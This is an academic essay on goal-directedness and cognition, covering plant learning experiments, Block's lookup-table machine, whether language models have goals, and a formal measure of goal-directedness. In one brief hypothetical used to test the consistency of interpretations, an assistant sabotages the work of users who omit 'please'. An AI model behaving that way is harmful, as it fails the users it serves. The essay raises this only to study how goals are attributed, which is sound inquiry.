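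Markel's untreated seedlings also behaved differently, which weakens the apparent refutation. They tended only slightly to grow towards where the light had last been, whereas all of those in the original study did. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, replied that a fan cannot become a signal for light if light itself doesn't reliably direct the plants' growth. They suspected that stray light had misdirected the seedlings, because Markel had packed the pipes closely into a small growth cabinet, whereas they had spaced theirs out in a dark room.

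Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, conceded that the cabinet had more background light but doubted that this explained the difference. Markel found the original result surprising because an hour of light is short for an experiment of this kind, earlier sessions had presented light from the opposite side, and the lamps shone mostly from above, which should produce only weak bending. Markel still accepted that peas might be able to learn.

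Each side seems to be right about the weakness in the other's case. Markel's experiment could not test learning properly, because the plants barely showed the response that the fan was supposed to trigger. But nobody has explained why that response was perfect in one laboratory and almost absent in another that followed the same protocol closely. MINT Lab, a group at the University of Murcia, has been attempting its own replication. Its *A case study of learning in plants* lists 11 problems with the procedure, from how to germinate the seedlings to the design of the apparatus. Segundo Ortin (2025), who favours attributing cognition to plants, concludes in *The Philosophy of Plant Cognition* that researchers cannot currently confirm or refute associative learning in plants.

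Other studies add little evidence. According to *Debunking a myth*, a sceptical review, most earlier studies date from the 1960s, and no one had replicated any of the positive results. A more recent study, *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants*, exposed tomatoes to ultrasound and drought together and reports that one stimulus alone then produced the same changes in gene activity as the other. A change in gene activity is a different kind of evidence from a change in growth, and this result also needs to be replicated.

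Even a successful replication would not settle whether peas have goals. A pea that grew towards a fan because fans had accompanied light might be doing no more than Heyes and Dickinson's pigeon did when it pecked at its signal.

### Risk and the roots of peas

Dener and colleagues reported in 2016 that pea roots respond to risk. As Segundo-Ortin and Calvo describe the experiment, the researchers cut off the tip of the main root so that side roots grew, then guided these into two pots. The nutrient concentration was constant in one pot and varied in the other. The plant grew more roots in the constant pot when that pot supplied enough nutrients for its needs, and more in the varying pot when it did not.

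This matches a theory from the study of animal foraging. If one bush reliably has eight berries and another has sixteen on some days and none on others, a bird that needs ten to survive the night should try the variable bush, while a bird that needs only six should stay with the reliable one. Schmid concluded in a commentary that theories of decision-making developed for animals and people can also apply to plants.

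The theory can apply without the plant making anything like a decision. Suppose a root's growth depends on the nutrient concentration immediately around it. It grows slowly when nutrients are very scarce, much faster as they increase, and only slightly faster still once they are plentiful. In an invented example, concentrations of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 produce 0, 1, 6, 9, 11 and 12 units of growth. In poor soil, a constant concentration of 2 produces 1 unit, while one that alternates between 0 and 4 produces an average of 3. In rich soil, a constant 8 produces 11 units, while alternating between 6 and 10 produces an average of 10.5. Roots that followed this rule would favour the varying pot when nutrients were scarce and the constant pot when they were plentiful, without anything in the plant comparing the pots or registering a risk.

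Researchers could test whether real pea roots work this way by growing roots at a range of constant concentrations, drawing the curve, and checking whether it predicts how a plant divides its growth between two pots. If it does, "sensitivity to risk" describes the outcome of a local rule. If the roots in one pot grow differently depending on what is in the other, in ways the curve does not predict, something in the plant must be combining information from both.

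Segundo-Ortin and Calvo acknowledge this kind of doubt. They cite another experiment, in which peas grew more roots in soil where nutrients were increasing than in richer soil where they were not. They take this as evidence that plants anticipate future conditions, but allow that the explanation may be similar to that for bacteria, which swim towards food by integrating chemical signals over time. They also accept that a plant may appear to weigh several factors when one cue is overriding another. For example, a root may turn away from salty soil because its response to salt cancels its response to gravity.

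### Climbing plants

The growing shoots of climbing plants sweep slowly in circles, and if they meet a suitable support they wind around it. *Sowing the seeds of intentionality* (Wang, Guerra and colleagues, 2021) reviews evidence that the movement adjusts to the support before the plant touches it. In one experiment, pea tendrils approaching a thin pole moved faster and spread further apart than tendrils approaching a thick one. Peas also made more small corrective movements when the task required more precision, as people do when reaching for an object. In another experiment, researchers moved a support every time a passionflower tendril came near, and the tendril kept changing direction to follow it.

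The passionflower meets the cybernetic standard of persistence and plasticity as well as a guided missile does. Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that such plants plan their movements and have intentions. They apply a list of conditions from the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, one of which is that the agent *feels* free to act or not. They argue that climbing plants meet this condition because they stop when a support is missing or unsuitable. A thermostat also turns the heating off when the room is warm, so stopping is very weak evidence of a feeling of freedom.

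ten Cate (2023), in *Plant sentience*, a commentary on a later article by Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, objects to their account of a similar case. They had written that a bean shoot that fails to reach a pole "straightens out and tries again", and had suggested that the plant controls this movement to attain a goal. ten Cate, who studies animal behaviour, thinks they confuse what a behaviour is for with what causes it. Black-headed gulls remove the broken shells from their nests after their chicks hatch. The biologist Niko Tinbergen showed that this protects the brood, because the white insides of the shells attract predators. He did not conclude that gulls remove shells *in order to* avoid predators. He varied the size, shape and colour of the shells to discover which features set off the behaviour.

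In the same article, ten Cate argues more generally that researchers who write about plants use "decision", "choice" and "anticipation" more freely than those who study animals, often where "response" would do, and so suggest more complex processes than the evidence supports. Ten Cate does not object to calling plants cognitive in a broad sense that covers even a simple response to a single stimulus. The problem arises when a writer uses the broad definition to justify the word and then draws conclusions from its richer associations.

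The criticism seems fair in the case of the pea tendrils. The experiments show that tendrils move differently towards thick and thin poles. A causal explanation would also need to identify what the plant detects from a distance and how this alters the movement. Researchers could then present a thick pole together with the signal of a thin one. If the tendrils kept making thin-pole movements however often they failed to grip the pole, the signal would explain the behaviour, and the goal of climbing would add nothing to the explanation.

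### How a flytrap counts to two

Much of the mechanism behind the Venus flytrap's behaviour is known. The plant has small hairs on the inner surface of its trap. Touching a hair once does not close the trap, but a second touch within about 20 to 30 seconds does. After five touches, the plant begins to secrete digestive enzymes. Segundo Ortin presents this as a case of numerosity, the ability to keep track of quantities.

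Lee (2023) explains in *What is cognitive about 'plant cognition'?* how a Venus flytrap closes. Touching a hair leaves an electrical charge in the trap, which drains away over some seconds. If another touch comes before the charge has gone, the total crosses a threshold and an electrical impulse makes the trap shut. If the second touch comes too late, the trap stays open. Requiring two touches probably prevents the plant from wasting energy on raindrops and on prey too small to be worth catching.

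The mechanism supports only part of what an observer who knew only the behaviour could reasonably say, which is that the plant remembers the first touch, counts the second and concludes that it has caught an insect. The charge carries information about a recent event and affects what happens next, so "memory" is defensible in a modest sense, and Lee calls it arguably a form of memory. "Counting" is harder to justify, because the trap has a quantity of charge and a threshold, and needs no state that stands for the number two. There is no sign that the plant concludes anything about insects, since nothing in this mechanism represents prey or compares the present situation with one in which the plant has been fed.

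Knowing the mechanism also improves prediction. The electrical account implies that two touches from a pencil will close the flytrap just as well as two from an insect, whereas someone who thinks the flytrap wants an insect might expect it to ignore the pencil.

### The demand for representations

Even if every reported ability were real, critics such as Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa would still deny that plants have cognition, an objection Lee calls the Representation Demarcation Challenge. They hold that behaviour is cognitive only if a cognitive process produces it, and that cognitive processes must compute over internal representations. On this view, even very sophisticated plant behaviour is not cognitive, because plants appear to have no such representations. The representations must also have "non-derived content", meaning they stand for things without anyone having assigned them a meaning.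 The words on a road sign fail this condition because their meaning comes only from human convention.

Adams compares plants to an automatic garage door, which stops closing when a sensor detects an object in the way. Information controls the door, but nobody thinks the door has thoughts, and Adams sees no more reason to attribute thoughts to a plant that folds its leaves when the temperature drops.

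Lee identifies two reasons in favour of this argument. First, explaining cognition as computation over representations has been productive in the study of people and other animals. Second, this approach keeps cognition distinct from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If learning were only a change in behaviour, it could not also cause that change.

Another test is whether a plant can be mistaken. Colaço (2022) reports in *Why studying plant cognition is valuable, even if plants aren't cognitive* that Adams thinks a person can mistakenly believe the sun is shining on them, whereas a plant's working sensors cannot be mistaken about sunlight. The mallow *Lavatera cretica* makes this less clear. Its leaves turn during the night to face the point where the sun will rise, and Segundo-Ortin and Calvo report that they keep doing so for several days without sunlight to track. If someone rotated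 the pot in the dark, the leaves would presumably face the wrong way at dawn, and something in the plant would then arguably be misrepresenting the direction of sunrise.

Adams answers that whether this counts as cognitive anticipation depends on the mechanism. That seems right, but it also means critics cannot rule out representations in plants before anyone has investigated the mechanism. Lee grants for the sake of argument that the evidence for plant representations is insufficient. Plant scientists rarely explain behaviour in these terms, and when they describe plants as computing, they often confuse a computer model of a plant with computation by the plant itself.

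One can accept the challenge only in part. Habituation might count as cognitive without any representation, even if having a goal requires a state that represents the outcome. The replies below concern cognition in general, so they are less effective in a dispute about goals.

### Four replies

Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reject the definition. They favour theories on which cognition is primarily intelligent behaviour, meaning that an organism interacts with its surroundings in adaptive, flexible and sophisticated ways that keep it alive. On these theories, representations are at most a late addition. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo argue that defining cognition by representations assumes these theories are false without arguing against them. They add that Adams's standard, which requires concepts and beliefs, might exclude many animals.

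They are right that the definition needs a defence, but so does their own. Ten Cate points out that being adaptive can't distinguish cognitive mechanisms from others, because evolution would hardly have preserved a mechanism that wasn't adaptive. Froese and Di Paolo, who support such theories, doubt that plants are cognitive, because plants, unlike animals, don't have to move and perceive to survive. Each side accuses the other of starting from the wrong definition, and Lee expects a stalemate.

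Lee proposes examining plants' capacities one at a time instead of asking whether plants have cognition. Researchers can ask whether peas acquire new responses to neutral stimuli, or whether the chemicals that carry signals between neurons have similar functions in plants, without agreeing on what cognition is. Lee compares this with the study of viruses, where a biologist could know whether viruses are alive without knowing in which ways they resemble living cells.

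Lee partly accepts the objection that this approach replaces the original question with a different one. It can't settle whether plants are really cognitive unless cognition is just a loose cluster of such capacities. But it does show how uneven the evidence is. Plants habituate, flytraps store a trace of a touch for half a minute, and some climbing plants pursue a moving support. Associative learning remains in doubt, and none of these experiments tested whether a plant's behaviour depends on how much the plant currently needs the outcome, as devaluation experiments do with rats.

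Colaço defends the research on different grounds, arguing that people who call plants cognitive are often proposing a hypothesis about what cognition might be, which researchers can test by looking for new and important similarities between plants and animals. The hypothesis can be useful even if it is false. In the nineteenth century, Camillo Golgi wrongly thought that the nervous system was one continuous network, but testing his theory taught anatomists a great deal about the brain. Similarly, researchers have found that the drugs that make people unconscious also immobilise plants, which may help to explain how anaesthetics work whether or not plants have minds.

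This defence requires its supporters to change the concept or give it up if the search turns up no important similarities. Colaço quotes a critic who noted that there are far more review articles than research papers about plant cognition, and agrees that the hypothesis needs new experiments.

*Beyond the Mark of the Cognitive* (2026) proposes the Explanatory Parity Heuristic, which compares explanations instead of looking for a definition. Suppose the best explanation of some ability in animals refers to a certain way of organising information, and the best explanation of a plant's behaviour refers to a similar organisation with a similar role. That is some reason to extend to the plant whatever researchers infer about the animal, but only for that ability. The reason disappears if another account explains the plant's behaviour equally well without the organised information. The paper applies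 the heuristic to the pea roots that respond to risk.

If a simple growth curve predicts how a plant's roots divide between pots, there is no need to mention risk, and the comparison with a foraging bird fails. The comparison between the flytrap and animals holds up better. According to Segundo Ortin, insects also use electrical impulses to keep track of small quantities, so the explanations for the flytrap and for insects may have something in common. But this supports only the claim that the flytrap stores a trace of recent touches, and doesn't show that it wants food.

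### What flexibility can show

Supporters and critics of plant cognition now agree about much of what plants do. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* (2026) argues that the dispute is less about the evidence than about how to interpret and describe it. For instance, when an insect wounds one leaf of a thale cress, a chemical signal sets off a wave of calcium that triggers defences in distant leaves. Both sides accept this, but they disagree over whether to call it information processing in a cognitive sense or just sophisticated physiology. The paper's account of the dispute fits the calcium wave better than it fits the peas, where the basic finding is still in question.

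The most recent reviews have not ended the disagreement. *Beyond the Mark of the Cognitive* cites a 2026 review by Segundo-Ortin, Ponkshe, Lee and Calvo for the claim that plants show complex, flexible behaviour of a kind that people often accept as cognitive in mammals. The paper lists a 2025 review by Shoot and colleagues among those that base the case for plant cognition on complex information processing. It then raises two difficulties for that strategy. "Information" has several meanings, and there is no agreement that processing information in any of these senses is enough for cognition.

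Flexibility is a matter of degree, and the plant experiments suggest that counting responses is a poor way to measure it. *Potentilla* has three responses to competition, each suited to the situation that produces it. Evolution could have supplied a separate rule for each pattern of shade. A plant with ten such rules would look more flexible without being any closer to having a goal. As with the spider *Portia*, observers who see a goal in such behaviour may not have thought of a rule that could produce it.

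Flexibility is more informative when the usual response stops working. Suppose experimenters gave *Potentilla* the pattern of shade that normally comes from tall, sparse neighbours, but arranged the lamps so that every runner grew into deeper darkness. A plant with a fixed rule would keep producing runners while the pattern lasted. If *Potentilla* stopped and grew upwards instead, its growth would depend on whether a response had brought it more light. The experimenters would then have to find out whether anything in the plant represented that outcome, or whether darkness at the tip of a runner just stops the runner from growing.

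## A machine that answers from a stored list

The plant *Potentilla* responds to shade in three ways, and three separate rules could produce those responses. If a system had a stored rule for every situation it could meet, changing the situation would not reveal that it was only following rules, because it would still respond suitably. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a system like this to show that even perfect behaviour does not guarantee intelligence.

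Block was attacking a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Intelligence can't be defined as passing the test, because the result depends on the judge. A judge might fail an intelligent machine for its machine-like style, or pass a mindless one. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and returning stock phrases. If a user mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

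Block therefore stated the best available behavioural definition of intelligence, which doesn't depend on a judge. Under this definition, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any possible sequence of remarks. The definition refers to a capacity so that it still counts a paralysed person, or a clever person pretending to be stupid, as intelligent. Block also granted, for the sake of argument, that "sensible" can be defined without mentioning minds.

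### The argument

A person can type only a limited amount in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines a huge team of programmers who list every such conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they write down what Block's Aunt Bertha might say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. The machine only repeats this process until the hour ends.

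The argument then runs as follows:

1. If the capacity to reply sensibly to anything is enough for intelligence, every possible machine with that capacity is intelligent.
2. A machine that looks up its replies in a complete list is possible, and it has that capacity.
3. That machine is not intelligent. Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
4. So the capacity is not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

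Block supports the third premise with a story about a man called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His games are excellent, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess. Similarly, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. But the machine is unintelligent because it only searches a list. Block says it would be just as unintelligent if the list had come into existence by cosmic accident.

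Block rejects prejudice against minds unlike our own. He argues that if Martians behaved like us but processed information very differently, it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. His argument rules out one kind of processing and leaves open how many other kinds could produce intelligence.

### From intelligence to goals

Older objections already count against defining particular desires by behaviour. Someone who wants an ice cream will take one only if they recognise it as ice cream and have no stronger reason to refuse. A perfect actor could also behave exactly like someone with a desire that the actor lacks. But the actor still wants to fool the audience, so this example shows only that behaviour may not reveal *which* goals an agent has. Block's machine might be an example of something that behaves as if it has goals but has none.

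A version of the machine could do the coding agent's job. Everything reaches the agent as text, so the programmers could list every possible sequence of instructions, test reports and library documentation, and store with each one the command that a diligent programmer who wanted the tests to pass would type next. This machine could make the same eleven attempts and could also pass a devaluation test. If a reader could learn from the text so far that speed reports had become worthless, the stored command would not request one. Nothing in the machine would represent what a report was worth, because the programmers would have worked out the right response in advance. So although Adams and Dickinson's experiment can rule out a habit strengthened by reward, neither it nor any other behavioural experiment can rule out a complete list.

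The claim that the machine lacks goals is more controversial than the claim that it lacks intelligence. On the cybernetic account, the machine has the goal of making the tests pass, because its behaviour is as persistent and plastic as a heat-seeking missile's. On Okasha's tentative suggestion, it has no goal, because it only matches the text so far against stored text, and no state inside it represents the tests passing. Someone who thinks that behaving like the missile is enough for having a goal will therefore reject the adapted argument, even when the machine is compared to a toaster.

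### How long the list would be

Block considers an objection based on the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Suppose that 10¹⁵ of these make sense, a figure that Block calls arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. Any of the 10¹⁵ sentences could fill each of the 100 places, so the number of possible conversations is

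(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

That figure is too high, because many of these sequences are not sensible conversations and the machine needs only one reply to each remark. Block also describes a version that stores conversations as a branching tree, with one reply after each possible remark. If the judge contributes 50 of the 100 sentences, the tree has (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. Even with one branch stored on every atom, the tree would fill about 10⁶⁷⁰ universes.

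The list for the coding agent would also be enormous. Suppose each attempt at the task could produce any of 1,000 different test reports. By the eleventh attempt the agent has read ten reports, which could have come in 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ different sequences. The machine needs a stored command for each sequence, and it needs further commands for any other faulty program or set of instructions.

Block argues that his machine only has to be logically possible, so it doesn't matter if it is too large to exist. The behavioural definition was a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a single possible counterexample refutes a claim of that kind. Block adds that the machine might even be physically possible if matter were infinitely divisible, because the list could then fit inside a human head. Imitating an ordinary person, who misreads sentences and gets bored, would also be easier than replying perfectly.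 A machine that combined a fairly small tree with some of ELIZA's tricks might manage it.

Block's answer succeeds against the definition, but the mere possibility of his machine does little to weaken behaviour as *evidence*. Cappelen and Dever (2025) make this point in *Going Whole Hog* with a different Jones, who is standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand. Jones could conceivably be innocent, but it is still reasonable to conclude that he is the murderer. They argue that Block's machine likewise shows only that behaviour could mislead us about minds, which we already knew.

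The size of the list makes behaviour better evidence. Since no complete list could fit in the universe, anyone who has a long, unscripted conversation with a real system can conclude that it isn't using one. Daniel Dennett suggested defining intelligence to reflect this limit, as the capacity to respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block replied that anyone who accepts this definition concedes the main point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on internal processing. He is right about the definition, but someone who treats behaviour as evidence of internal processing already accepts that the processing matters.

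Behaviour doesn't so easily rule out Block's smaller machine, which combines stored conversations with tricks. That is the more realistic worry about language models.

### Do language models work this way?

A language model is not literally a stored list. Millière and Buckner report that models memorise some of their training text word for word, but can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text that appears nowhere in the training data. The training text is also too small to supply such a list, since about 10¹³ words could cover almost none of the 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. A more careful sceptic holds that models succeed on tasks similar to ones they have seen, by filling in the gaps between memorised examples, and often fail on really new tasks.

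*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses a failure that looks like answering from a stored list. In an old riddle, a car crash kills a father and injures his son, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. When users changed the riddle so that the mother had died in the crash, or stressed that the surgeon was a man, language models still gave this answer. A machine that found the closest stored question and printed its answer would make the same mistake.

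But people make similar mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say "two" without noticing that it was Noah's ark. We don't conclude from this that they can't reason. Other failures have little to do with reasoning. Models have struggled to count the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than ten letters, which Grzankowski and colleagues compare to a problem with perception. These researchers are right that isolated failures prove little. However, the model's failure on the riddle does suggest that it was retrieving a familiar answer. If an agent failed this way whenever a task departed slightly from a familiar one, that would be strong evidence for the sceptic's view.

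Models might also be echoing other people's intelligence even when they write something new. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* partly defends the view that they are like photocopiers or printing presses, which pass on content without creating any. It argues that even new text can inherit its meaning from the human writing the model was trained on. But models can also make up a name for something new, as a coding agent may do whenever it names a function it has just written. No earlier writer used that name for that thing, so it is hard to see how the name could have inherited its meaning.

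Block allows that if engineers built a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is not merely that of its parents. By this standard, it doesn't matter that a language model learned everything from people. Whether its intelligence is its own depends on what it has learned to do internally, and there is some evidence that models plan ahead.

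### The next-token objection

Many people think that a language model works internally by predicting the next token, so there is no need to suppose that it wants anything. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this kind of argument succeeds only if the explanation in terms of prediction competes with the explanation in terms of beliefs and desires, so that accepting one means rejecting the other. The explanation in terms of prediction must also be the better one.

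The two explanations may not compete. Brain activity can explain why someone reaches for a glass, and thirst can explain it too. Anyone who thinks these kinds of explanation conflict in language models has to say why they don't conflict in people. Many tasks can also take the form of predicting text. Continuing "2 + 2 =" correctly is an arithmetic task, and learning to predict text may involve learning to do arithmetic. To predict what a good programmer would type after a failed test, a model may have to work out what would make the test pass.

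Even if the explanations compete, the next-token explanation may not be better. It is simpler, but simplicity favours it only if the two are otherwise equally good. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that the next-token explanation can account for any output after the fact but doesn't predict which one will occur. The hypothesis that the coding agent wants the tests to pass does make predictions, but so does a more specific rival, such as a habit of switching libraries whenever the same error appears twice. That rival does compete with the goal explanation, and researchers can test it by repeating an error when switching libraries cannot help.

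Grzankowski and colleagues make an exception for a model's descriptions of conscious experience. Its training text contains many such descriptions, which plausibly explains why it can produce them without having any such experiences. The same reasoning seems to apply to a model's statements about what it wants, but less to its actions, because imitating what people say about wanting would not get an agent round an obstacle.

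They then defend a position they call modest inflationism, which holds that people's readiness to attribute beliefs and desires to language models is evidence that the models have them, as long as we understand these states in an undemanding way and other evidence doesn't undermine the attribution. Their example of an undemanding account is Jerry Fodor's version of representationalism. They admit that this account may be false of human desires, but think it would still identify a simpler mental state.

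The main weakness of this position is that Fodor's account, though less demanding than an account of consciousness, still requires an internal state with the right content and causal role. Everyday attributions may be a good reason to look for such a state in a model, but they can't show that the model has one.

### Taking what we observe at face value

Cappelen and Dever argue for a much bolder conclusion, that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent with beliefs, desires and plans. They start by observing that it answers questions. Answering a question is an action, they say, anything that acts has intentions, and anything with intentions has the goal of carrying them out. They think each step is a reasonable inference unless there is strong evidence against it, like those we make about other people all the time, but they don't claim that the steps hold by definition.

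Cappelen and Dever defend the starting point by arguing that people are extremely good at detecting minds. We hardly ever mistake a person for a mindless object or a refrigerator for a thinking one, and they would put our reliability well above 99%. A vast number of users have talked to ChatGPT at length, knowing that it has no body, and have concluded that it understands them. In their view, ELIZA doesn't show that people are easily fooled, because the illusion never lasted. One vice-president, unaware that ELIZA was a program, wrote "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences.

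The strongest reason for doubt is that this record of success comes from easy cases. Until recently, nearly everything that could hold a long and sensible conversation was a person, and people have goals. Language models would sound purposeful whether or not they had goals, because they learned from human writing. Cappelen and Dever consider whether we detect minds only by recognising people, and reply that we also attribute minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. But the author of a story decides whether its creatures have minds, so our reactions to them can't show that we detect minds reliably. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with earlier work that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions.

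In their murder example, the mere possibility that Jones is innocent does not weaken the case against him. But if the police learned that a theatre company was rehearsing a murder in that room, the knife would be much weaker evidence. Training on human writing is like the rehearsal because we know it happened and it could explain the behaviour we observe.

Other philosophers reject a later step. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words could have literal meanings only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. Cappelen and Dever would reason in the opposite direction, from the premise that ChatGPT plainly tells us that Paris is the capital of France to the conclusion that it must have whatever intentions that requires. Each side takes as obvious a claim that the other denies, so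 more examples of ChatGPT answering questions will not settle the dispute.

Cappelen and Dever also explain how a model could have acquired goals. Training keeps weights that score well and changes those that score badly, much as natural selection preserves some traits and eliminates others. They note that such a history gives the heart the aim of circulating blood. But the heart doesn't want to circulate blood. A history of selection can explain what a behaviour is for without showing that the system has a goal, as with the gulls and their eggshells.

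They doubt that looking inside a model would help much. Researchers might find a part of an image-recognition network that responds most strongly to a pattern they think looks like a dog's snout. But the researchers supplied that label, and the network may not represent snouts at all. This is a fair warning about labelling patterns, but a weaker objection to interventions on internal states, like the one that disrupted verb agreement.

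### What ChatGPT wants

Goldstein and Lederman instead rely on interpretationism, the view behind Dennett's intentional stance. On this view, behaviour doesn't have to be evidence of some further fact about goals. Goldstein and Lederman accept that no single set of beliefs and desires fits a model across all its uses, so the question is what a more limited system wants, such as ChatGPT in its usual role as an assistant.

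An interpretationist could attribute to the model a desire to help the user or a desire to predict the next token. To predict the model's output from the second desire, an observer has to know which text is likely to come next, and the easiest way to work that out is to ask what a helpful assistant would write. The observer can make the same predictions more directly from the desire to help, so an interpretationist has good reason to prefer attributing that desire.

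Goals can explain a model's behaviour only if the model behaves consistently. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation. If an assistant helped a user who asked politely but sabotaged the work of one who left out "please", an interpretationist would have to add an exception to its supposed desire to help. With enough exceptions, the set of desires would no longer be as simple as Goldstein and Lederman require, and the interpretationist would have to conclude that the assistant lacked those desires. Experimenters could test the model's consistency by rewording requests, without looking inside it.

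Block's machine raises a more serious difficulty, because Aunt Bertha's beliefs and desires would predict its replies very well. An interpretationist therefore seems committed to saying that the machine wants whatever Aunt Bertha wants. They could accept this, on the grounds that nobody will ever meet such a machine and our concept of wanting didn't develop to deal with it. Or they could say that a system has no goals if it only looks up replies that someone else prepared. They could then still attribute goals to language models on the basis of behaviour, but they would be assuming that the models don't work in that way.

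## A mouse looking for cheese: inferring goals from choices

Interpretationists judge a proposed goal by how well it predicts a system's behaviour, which can range from perfectly to hardly at all. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure this that builds on Dennett's intentional stance. In its example, a mouse is in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and then moves either towards it or away from it.

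### How well a goal predicts choices

The calculation starts from the mouse's *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose this mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The calculation also needs a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome to represent the mouse's supposed preferences. Here it assigns 1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it.

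An observer then has to work out how a mouse with this goal would behave. It might not always succeed, because a mouse with a poor sense of smell could want cheese as much as any other. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every possible level of success. For each level they take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does. They then find the policy in this set that best predicts the mouse's actual choices, and compare its predictions with blind guessing:

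score = max over *q* of E[ Σ ( ln *q*(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*k*) ) ]

Here, *q* is one of the policies in the set, *s* is what the mouse observes and *d* is what it does. There are *k* available actions, so a blind guess gives each one a probability of 1/*k*. Σ sums over all the mouse's decisions, and E averages over its actual behaviour. The logarithm, ln, is higher when a prediction gave more probability to what the mouse did.

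With a single choice between two directions, the set contains one policy for every probability *q* of moving towards the cheese. If the mouse's own probability is *p*, the score for a given *q* is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*) + ln 2, which is highest when *q* equals *p*. The results, in units called nats, are:

- for *p* = 0.5, −0.69 + 0.69 = 0
- for *p* = 0.8, (0.8 × ln 0.8) + (0.2 × ln 0.2) + ln 2 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19
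- for *p* = 1, 0 + 0.69 = 0.69.

The score measures evidence. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese in 16 trials out of 20. That record is about 47 times as likely if the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 as it is if the mouse chooses at random. The natural logarithm of 47 is about 3.85, which is 20 times the score for a single trial.

A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the set includes policies that do worse than chance. MacDermott and colleagues want the score to reflect how unlikely the mouse is to get its results by accident, and it is also unlikely to miss the cheese every time by accident. They mention that one could give such policies a negative score, but for simplicity they don't.

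The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, so a coding agent that chooses among thousands of commands could score far higher than the mouse without being any more determined.

If the observer doesn't know what the goal might be, the method tries every utility function in some class and takes the highest score. The choice of class matters a great deal, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs would not be very insightful. For the coding agent, an observer would learn more from utility functions that depend on the test results.

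### An empty grid, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the measure fails in several variations on the example. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so no strategy is better than another for reaching it, and wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They conclude that, without some qualification, the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

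The formula gives the opposite result. If nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese, all policies are equally successful, and the most random of them is blind guessing, so the score is zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove this for any utility function that the agent's decisions cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the proof but reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this case, so a score of zero doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal.

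A lack of evidence for goal-directedness need not mean a lack of goal-directedness, as MacDermott and colleagues agree. A mouse that searches every corner of an empty grid may well want cheese. Adams and Dickinson's rats are a more awkward case. Pressing the lever produced no food during their final test, so their pressing would score zero with respect to getting food. The test was informative because the experimenters compared two groups of rats that valued the food differently, and the score leaves that comparison out.

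Another variation replaces the mouse with a stone, which cannot move and so is trivially doing the best it can. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the same proof may deal with this case, and it does. If the stone has only one option, a blind guess about what it will do is certain to be right, and no goal can improve on that guess. An agent may also score low because it can't reach a goal, so Everitt and colleagues have proposed a measure that first estimates what the agent is able to do.

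Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole, which the mouse falls into whichever way it goes. They think the result depends on how one draws the causal model, since the mouse's moves could lead to different states with the same utility. MacDermott and colleagues state their result for cases in which no causal path leads from the decisions to the utility, but the same reasoning applies whenever every policy has the same expected utility. That is true here, so the score is again zero. It could be above zero only if the utility function depended on something the mouse could influence, such as how long it took to fall in.

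### More specific goals and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard's other objections are harder to answer. A mouse that goes for the cheese might want to eat it now, keep it for later or prevent anyone else from eating it. All three goals would lead to the same move in the original grid, so they get the same score. An observer could separate some of them by changing the situation, for example by making the cheese inedible until the next day. But there will always be a more specific goal that the observer has not yet tested for.

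One of MacDermott and colleagues' own theorems, about intermediate steps, illustrates the problem. If the mouse's moves affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, its best score for a goal about cheese is at least as high as its best score for a goal about hunger. A mouse that cares only about its hunger will therefore seem to want cheese for its own sake.

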